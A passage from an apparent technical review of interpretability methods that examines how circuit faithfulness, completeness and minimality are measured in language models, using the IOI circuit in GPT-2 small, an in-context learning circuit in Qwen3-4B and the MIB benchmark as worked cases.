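Even if the head's output favours the answer, an earlier component may have computed it. For example, the output of the heads that produce "Apple" favours that answer, but the model first had to recall that Apple owns Beats Music. Changing the token that the head reads helps to distinguish copying from recall. If "Anna" replaces "Mary" in the prompt, a model that copies will answer "Anna". If "YouTube" replaces "Beats Music", a model that recalls the owner will answer "Google", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

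## Completeness: how to tell whether a circuit leaves steps out

Even a simple behaviour can involve dozens of heads and several MLPs, which researchers collect into a circuit and offer as the explanation. The fourth premise of the inference from pattern to output, that no important step is missing, then applies to the whole circuit. It fails if the model uses a component that the circuit leaves out.

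### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria when they published their circuit for the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small picks one of two names. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside C, and F(M) is the same average for the intact model. M \ K means the model without the components in K.

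- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness:* |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- *Minimality:* for every component v in C, there is some subset K of the other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit is complete if it behaves like the full model even after the same components are removed from both. If the model has a backup component that the circuit lacks, removing the original component will stop the circuit from doing the task, but the model will still be able to do it.

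The minimality criterion excludes components that do nothing. Without it, the whole model would count as a perfect circuit. A component looks useless when a substitute can do its job, so the criterion allows researchers to remove the substitute before testing the component.

Many papers report faithfulness as a share instead of a gap. Arora and colleagues use

faithfulness score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

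where F(∅) is the result of ablating every component that could be in a circuit. Subtracting it matters because the model may still prefer one answer after the ablation. The ideal score is 1.

### The cheaper test

A full test of completeness has to try every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Many researchers instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

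removal score = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Arora and colleagues call this number completeness. Its ideal value is 0, so lower is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the opposite scale, on which 0.998 is nearly perfect. In that paper's tests of 75 circuits from five models, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

The removal test is Wang and colleagues' test with K equal to the whole circuit, and faithfulness is their test with K empty. A paper that reports only these two scores has therefore checked two of 67 million possible subsets.

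### OR, AND and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a toy model to show what each score can miss. Two heads, A and B, feed one nonlinear unit. Each head writes 1, or 0 if someone ablates it, and x is their sum. The unit can combine them in three ways:

- *OR gate:* 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 if at least one head is working.
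- *AND gate:* ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are working.
- *Additive gate:* x itself. In this version, B writes 1.5 instead of 1.

Suppose that a researcher proposes the circuit {A}, which wrongly leaves out B:

| Gate | Both heads | Only A | Only B | Neither | Faithfulness score of {A} | Removal score of {A} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
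| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the OR gate, the circuit's faithfulness score is perfect because A alone is enough to produce the answer. But removing A leaves the behaviour intact, so the circuit must be incomplete. With the AND gate, the removal score is perfect because the gate fails without A, and only the faithfulness score shows that something is missing. With the additive gate, neither score is perfect.

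A removal score of 0 therefore shows that the model depends on something in the circuit, but the circuit may still leave out other steps. In an extreme example from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI prompts. A circuit consisting of only this MLP would pass the removal test, even though it would not explain how the model chooses a name.

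The two scores add up to 2 for the OR gate, 0 for the AND gate and 1 for the additive gate. A sum well above 1 suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model duplicate each other's work, and a sum well below 1 suggests that they depend on each other. The sum is only a rough guide, since real models mix all three gates. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons that, on its own, keeps 95% of the model's probability for the word "eat". Removing those neurons leaves 20%. The sum is 1.15, so there is probably some redundancy, and something outside the circuit can still partly produce the answer.

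### Recovering all three gates

Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising and keep the connections whose corruption changes the output. Chen and colleagues combine this with denoising, which restores connections in a corrupted run. The table shows how much each changes the toy model's output when applied to head A:

| Gate | Corrupting A | Restoring A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
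| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum is above zero for all three gates, so the combined method finds A in each. Comparing the two lists of connections also shows each connection's gate type. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds to OR gates, and those that both find to additive gates.

How much of an OR gate noising finds depends on the search method. A method that estimates each connection's effect while leaving all the others intact finds neither A nor B. A greedy search, which discards unimportant connections as it goes, finds one of them. Corrupting A doesn't change the output, so the search discards A for good. When it then corrupts B, the output collapses, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

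Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and choosing a pronoun such as "themselves". They compared circuits with the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated the search with different random seeds. Among IOI circuits of 5,000 connections found with a learned mask, pairs found by noising alone had on average about 510 more differences than pairs found by the combined method. This fits their account, because a search that keeps only one branch of each OR gate may keep a different branch each time.

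In the IOI task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a name mover needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that fed one S-inhibition head.

Sorting the connections works only if the noising and denoising circuits are of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will misclassify them as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections, which they treat as an assumption. They also judged completeness by the removal test, which needs only one connection from each AND gate. They acknowledge that their circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, so the practical benefit is still unclear.

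### Gaps that both scores miss

Chen and colleagues analyse gates that feed directly into the output. When one gate feeds another, a circuit can have perfect faithfulness and removal scores and still be incomplete. Suppose that a model answers correctly only if head A works together with either head B or head D, and that a researcher proposes the circuit {A, B}:

| Removed from both (K) | Left in the circuit | Circuit's output | Left in the model | Model's output |
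|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B | 1 | A, B, D | 1 |
| A and B | Nothing | 0 | D | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | B, D | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | A, D | 1 |

The first row gives a faithfulness score of 1 and the second a removal score of 0, both ideal. Only the last row shows that D is missing. The IOI task resembles this example because the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads and also have backups.

Searching again after removing the circuit would not find D either, since D does nothing without A. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of check in four models. After the removal, the same search method found no other circuit with meaningful faithfulness. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different search objective would find.

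Testing only some of the subsets can miss a gap that shows up in very few of them. Suppose a 26-head circuit differs from the model only when three particular heads are removed and four others are kept. If each head is removed with probability one half, a random subset has a 1 in 128 chance of meeting this condition, and the chance that at least one of ten such subsets meets it is about 7.5%. A random subset also removes about half of the circuit, so the outputs may match only because both the circuit and the model have failed.

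Even testing every subset can miss components that cancel each other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units, each of which equals the input x when x is between 0 and 1. The output is

v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x

The circuit {v₃} also outputs x. Removing v₃ from both the circuit and the network makes both output 0, because v₁ and v₂ cancel in the network. The circuit therefore passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test for every subset. Yet ablating v₁ alone changes the network's output from x to 0. The test does not detect this because it only removes components already in the circuit.

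*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the example to show how a search for small circuits can fail. Removing any one of the three units changes the output, so a search that removes units one at a time keeps all three and never finds the smaller circuit {v₃}. All three units would also pass the minimality criterion. The smaller circuit is enough to predict the network's output but not what happens when v₁ fails, so whether it is the better explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

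### How the IOI circuit scored

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of new prompts.

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. They took ten at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search for subsets on which the circuit and the model differed most. The random subsets and the classes produced only small differences. The greedy search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The share in the faithfulness result is also 87%, by coincidence.) The circuit is therefore not complete by their own definition.

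Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the subsets from the greedy search reveal about the missing steps. One subset consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Another has a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads.

They also compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers and some other heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, so by this measure it was more faithful than the full circuit. This is probably because some of the heads it left out raise the right name's logit and others lower it. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model kept much more of its performance, which showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The greedy search produced similarly large differences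 for both circuits, so adding the extra heads fixed the gaps found by the first two tests but not those found by the greedy search.

Gong and colleagues tried to fill one gap automatically. They started from an incomplete IOI circuit and added the heads whose importance grew most when the name movers were missing. This reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them narrowly. Once three of the four S-inhibition heads have been removed, removing the last one (head 10 in layer 8) reduces the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22% of the model's logit difference. For two of the backup heads, the largest change that Wang and colleagues report is from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1% of the model's logit difference. They accepted this as a real effect, but the criterion doesn't set a minimum effect size.

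### The MLPs that kept running

Wang and colleagues left all 12 MLPs, the embeddings and the normalisation steps running in every experiment, so none of these results tests an account based on attention heads alone. The 87% is the score of 26 heads and 12 MLPs together, although diagrams of the circuit show only the heads.

The completeness test could not have revealed a missing MLP either. Both C \ K and M \ K contained every MLP, so any step an MLP carried out was present in both.

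In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that ablating any single MLP after the first had little effect. Ablating all of them except the first changed the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. All 144 heads were still in place, so no selection of heads could have done the task in the usual way without these MLPs.

The result doesn't show what the MLPs contribute. Any one of them might be enough, as in an OR gate, or each might make a small contribution to a larger total. Ablating 11 MLPs at once also gives the later heads inputs unlike any they normally receive, and this alone could cause the failure. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work. Until someone answers it, the circuit is good evidence about how information moves between the names and the last word, but not a complete account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

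### A circuit for learning from examples

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the same criteria to Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 1,152 heads. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each example in their prompts has a sentence, an arrow and a made-up label. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The last line has a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label.

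According to Gao and Gao, the model does this in four steps:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 heads write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the residual stream at the label that follows it.
2. At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend from the arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
4. Heads and MLPs in the last layers turn the result into logits.

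Two other mechanisms control this process. If no label in the prompt has appeared twice, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy little. About two dozen "brake" heads also counteract the readers' bias toward the most recent label. An attention map would show that a reader attends to "bar", but not that it does so because the vector there stores the class of the preceding sentence.

Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. A margin of 1 nat means that the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. To test faithfulness, they kept the outputs of the named heads at the final arrow and replaced those of all the other heads there with values from other prompts.

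They started with 67 heads. To find what was missing, they removed the remaining heads one band of layers at a time and then screened heads individually, which added 12 and brought the total to 79. Experiments with ordinary words as labels later added another 110. Their reported results correspond to these margins, in nats:

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
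|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads from the same layers | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 49% and 59%, and replacing the other heads with averages gives 60% and 77%. Such scores are easy to get wrong. Gao and Gao at first took the replacement values from a prompt with the same sentences and a different pair of made-up labels, so the replaced heads still carried useful information. This made the 79-head circuit appear to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on the "foo" and "bar" prompts. With the mistake corrected, the circuit fell short by 0.28 nats.

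Much of what the 79 heads lacked came from the first 20 layers, where Gao and Gao could not name the missing parts. Almost no head there had a noticeable effect on its own, but removing all the unnamed ones together reduced performance by 0.16 nats on one set of labels and 0.29 on the other. A complete list would have to include hundreds of heads that each contribute a few thousandths of a nat.

Screening heads one at a time can also badly underestimate their combined effect. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 together reduced performance by 0.36 nats on the "zorp" and "quil" prompts, while their individual effects added up to a reduction of only 0.01. Removing some of these heads improved performance when the others were intact, but not when the others were also removed.

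The circuit does not satisfy minimality in a strong sense, because removing any single reader cost at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, which removes other heads first.

Their faithfulness test covers only the last part of the process because they replaced heads only at the final arrow. Everything at the earlier positions ran normally, including the steps that store each sentence's class at its label. Separate experiments do provide evidence for those steps. As in the IOI study, the test replaced only heads and left the MLPs running. In another experiment, removing the MLPs outside the last layers worsened predictions by 1.1 nats with made-up labels and 3.8 nats with ordinary words, so these results don't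 support an attention-only account.

### What a score above 100% means

The 189-head circuit's margin is 2.6 times the intact model's for one pair of labels and 2.1 times for the other. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, usually because the circuit leaves out components that oppose that answer.

If one head adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, the model's total is 3, and a circuit with only the first head scores 5/3, or 167%. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the IOI circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the model's.

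A circuit may score high because the method used to select its components ignored part of the mechanism. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that choosing the connections with the most positive effects gives a circuit that performs better but omits important connections with negative effects.

A ratio can also be large because the model's preference is weak. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness score of 3.48 for a circuit that processes temporarily ambiguous sentences, although the researchers had deliberately included components that favour each reading. If the model only slightly favours one reading over the other, a small absolute error changes the ratio a lot.

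In Qwen3-4B, the components left out of the circuit are mostly more heads that lower the margin. Gao and Gao removed the heads outside the 189-head circuit one band of layers at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. On the "foo" and "bar" prompts, removing them raised the margin by 0.40 nats in layers 20 to 27 and by 0.35 nats in layers 28 to 35, but lowered it by 0.07 nats in the first 20 layers.

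Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the circuit is missing few of the heads that support the right answer at the final arrow. It is also missing heads that oppose the answer, which the model uses too. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by the size of the gap between circuit and model, in either direction. By that definition, the 189-head circuit is further from the model than the 79-head circuit. On the "foo" and "bar" prompts, its gap is 0.89 nats, compared with 0.28 for the 79-head circuit. Keeping no heads gives a gap of 0.69 nats, but that run loses the behaviour, while the 189-head circuit exaggerates it.

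The removal test doesn't detect heads that oppose the answer but are missing from the circuit. In the instruction-tuned model, removing the circuit's 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 nats on one pair of labels and 1.00 on the other. Removing every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00, so the removal score is almost exactly 0. The missing heads were still running when only the 189 were removed, but they probably had little left to counteract because the heads that support the answer were gone.

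## How far circuit scores depend on the method of measurement

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. A different, equally reasonable method can give the same circuit a very different score.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They list six choices that researchers have to make:

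- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Researchers also have to choose a metric, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers.

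### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of heads, connections and token positions, but their score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages over three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit with other procedures:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
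| Take replacement values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

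The last change is only in the arithmetic, in whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the second method, and a few prompts in the IOI data scored tens of thousands of percent.

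A circuit can also match the model well on average but badly on many prompts. In some of these tests, the middle half of the scores spanned about 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Another example is a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy dropped to zero when Miller and colleagues took the replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Those values push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas averages reduce its accuracy to about 33%, the level expected from chance. This result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate the recall step rather than find a full circuit.

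### Connections that the explanation leaves out

One weakness of ablating whole components is that the remaining components keep all their connections to one another, including those that are not part of the explanation.

Suppose researchers propose that head A affects the answer only through a later MLP, but in the model A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and 1 through the MLP. If they ablate every component except A and the MLP, both paths remain and the circuit scores 100%. If they keep only the connections in the proposed explanation, this removes the direct path and the score drops to 33%.

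*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's source components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in circuits from five Pythia models.

The IOI circuit, by contrast, scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit. Some of those connections may carry signals that make the model less likely to predict the right name. Ablating whole components therefore doesn't always raise a circuit's score, but the resulting score always depends partly on connections outside the explanation.

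A circuit description can similarly omit token positions that matter. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that fills in argument names in a Python function's documentation. It did poorly when they let its heads act only at the positions the original researchers had named. The heads apparently contributed significantly at other positions too.

### The replacement value is part of the task

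Miller and colleagues say that if a circuit consists of connections, researchers should test it by ablating connections. There is often no right choice of replacement value for the ablated connections, because different values test different tasks.

Whether a connection in a circuit seems necessary can depend on what replaces its value. One example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of the tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes the information about position, so the connection seems essential.

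An earlier study compared three automatic search methods, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit, and all three used or approximated replacement values from other prompts instead of zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to search for connections and redefined the correct circuit to match the replacement values the methods used. All three then recovered it perfectly.

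In the IOI task, replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name. A circuit found this way explains how GPT-2 small selects between names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to include that step.

### Several circuits for one network

Even a well-chosen test may not single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second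 but not first".

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 valid readings per circuit.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. A set of neurons passed the test if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

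The median number of circuit readings grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The circuits only had to reproduce the right outputs, so a removal test might have ruled out some of them. The two algorithms passed a much stricter test, which was to predict the effects of interventions inside the network.

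*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason to expect fewer distinct mechanisms than circuits. The paper searched for circuits that perform a copying task, in which a model is given "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and has to output "D". Searches using tokens of different frequencies found circuits with different connections, and rare tokens gave larger circuits. This could suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

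The evidence went against this. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by most of the frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from rare and common tokens were also interchangeable. Repeating a search with tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits too, so many of the differences came from the search itself. Such differences are expected with OR gates, where a search may keep either of two branches.

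A control experiment makes the negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests behind the negative result detected the difference. Those tests could still miss small differences, differences between token positions, or differences between features within a component.

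Some of the 85 XOR circuits may therefore share a mechanism, as the copying circuits seem to. But this doesn't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of readings, because those readings disagree about what the circuit computes. Swapping the copying circuits' internal values gives good evidence that they do the same thing, but in the XOR network, two different algorithms passed a perfect version of that kind of test. The models may well have one copying mechanism even though the tests don't show which algorithm it uses.

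Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but someone who claims to have found the model's algorithm has to rule out the others. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* addresses the narrower problem of unstable searches, and recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

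### Explanations of random networks

A method can also produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

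*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this to some extent. The paper also lists studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods for matching algorithms to networks produced plausible explanations of random networks.

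A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but the network has never learned to use it, so the classifier's success is not evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a random model of the same design, which shows how much of the result depends on training. Researchers can also randomise only some layers, or use a partly trained model, to find where or when the result appears. For classifiers trained on activations, comparing with a random network eliminated some false findings and made others much weaker. Comparing with a random network can't solve the XOR problem, though, because a trained network can have many valid explanations that a random one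 lacks.

For circuits in language models, a random circuit in the trained model is often a more useful comparison than a fully random network. The random network can't do the task, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to preserve.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often.
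- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- *Minimality:* every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections from random paths that the researchers add to it.

They applied the tests to two compiled networks and four published circuits. One of the published circuits continues repeated text, which researchers call induction.

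| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail it. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes when the test finds no clear difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

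The IOI and year-comparison circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Random circuits are easy to beat even at this size. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the circuit will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Beating random circuits of equal size is therefore a minimum requirement. It shows that the choice of connections wasn't arbitrary, but not that the circuit is complete.

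Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But for IOI and the year comparison, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model, which should be impossible if damage measures importance. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed parts' values with values from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. It may be because removing only the circuit leaves the heads that oppose it running, which can push the output past neutral.

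A removal score also depends on what the rest of the model is allowed to do in response. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of removing the IOI name movers and their backups separately. The backups appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. The order reversed when the effects were averaged over tests that held some later components at their original values, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

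Removing a circuit may break unrelated abilities, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. In Qwen3-1.7B, one common search method matched the best methods on four of five tasks when only damage to the intended task counted. After the subtraction, its score was negative on three of the five, meaning that removing those circuits harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

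### Networks with known circuits and the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing search methods on the same tasks, models and replacement prompts. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models.

The benchmark also includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in this circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ablating each connection separately, which measures its effect exactly, scored only 0.28, though the same method had found some of the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They had used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and testing connections one at a time misses their combined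 effects. So finding faithful circuits in one model doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right connections in another.

Language models have no known circuit to compare with, so MIB measures faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model. It combines the results into two scores because researchers use faithfulness both to find circuits that do the task well and to find circuits that behave like the model. For the first purpose, MIB uses the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. For the second, it uses the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

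Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 over half the range of circuit sizes and 3 over the other half. The method's CPR is 1.5, better than the 1.0 scored by circuits that match the model at every size. Its CMD is also 1.5, far worse than those circuits' perfect score of 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The table shows some scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. The CPR for random circuits is approximate and comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026).

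| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, a gradient-based estimate of each connection's effect | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four search methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Keeping only connections with consistent effects | 0.02 | 1.89 |

Except for the random circuits, the two scores in each row must come from different circuits. If faithfulness averages 1.85 across sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, so a score of 0.03 can't describe the same circuits. A method can therefore do well on both measures only by producing different circuits for each.

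Matryoshka Attribution, a method that learns a single ranking of components for circuits of every size, led the official leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full models do. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the range of sizes it covers consists of circuits containing more than half of the model, which are of little use as explanations.

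The ranking changes when circuits are scored by CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared circuits from their own method with the published circuits of the leader, Matryoshka Attribution, on 12 combinations of model and task. They added up 1 − CMD, so a perfect total would be 12. Their method scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0, which correspond to average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random circuits in MIB have a CMD of about 0.7, although those consist of connections and the Matryoshka Attribution circuits here consist of whole components. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Matryoshka Attribution, because it was trained to maximise the logit difference, an objective that does not penalise overshooting. Its circuits also recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes than those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

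Arora and colleagues report CMD scores for RelP, the method they used to find circuits of neurons. In Llama 3.1, RelP had the best score on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. Which method is best overall on MIB depends on whether a circuit should perform the task or imitate the model.

### What a reported score should state

Researchers should report a circuit's score with enough detail for readers to tell which claim it tests. They should name the parts they ablated, the parts they left running, the replacement values, the token positions, the prompts and the formula. They should also give the spread across prompts and the score of a relevant alternative, such as random circuits of the same size. If they claim the circuit is the only explanation, they should say how many different circuits repeated searches produced. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding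 and testing circuits, reports its measures separately because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

A fuller description of the IOI circuit than "87% faithful" would state that its 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on two-name prompts from 15 templates, with all 12 MLPs running. It would also state that the test replaced the output of every other head, and of these 26 heads at positions outside the circuit, with its average at that position over three-name prompts. The test therefore didn't check the MLPs or the particular connections between heads, and it used only 15 kinds of sentence.

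## Whether an attention-based explanation holds on other inputs

The fifth premise of the inference from attention pattern to output is that the explanation holds on all the inputs the claim covers. A head that attends to the termination clause when a model answers a question about one contract may not attend to the relevant clause in other contracts. The premise can fail because the head does something else on other text, or because the model uses a different mechanism to produce the same kind of answer when the wording changes.

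### Three heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study what a head does across a large, varied body of text. The tool collects the passages where a head attends most strongly and uses QK attribution to list the features that contribute to each attention score. They tried it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

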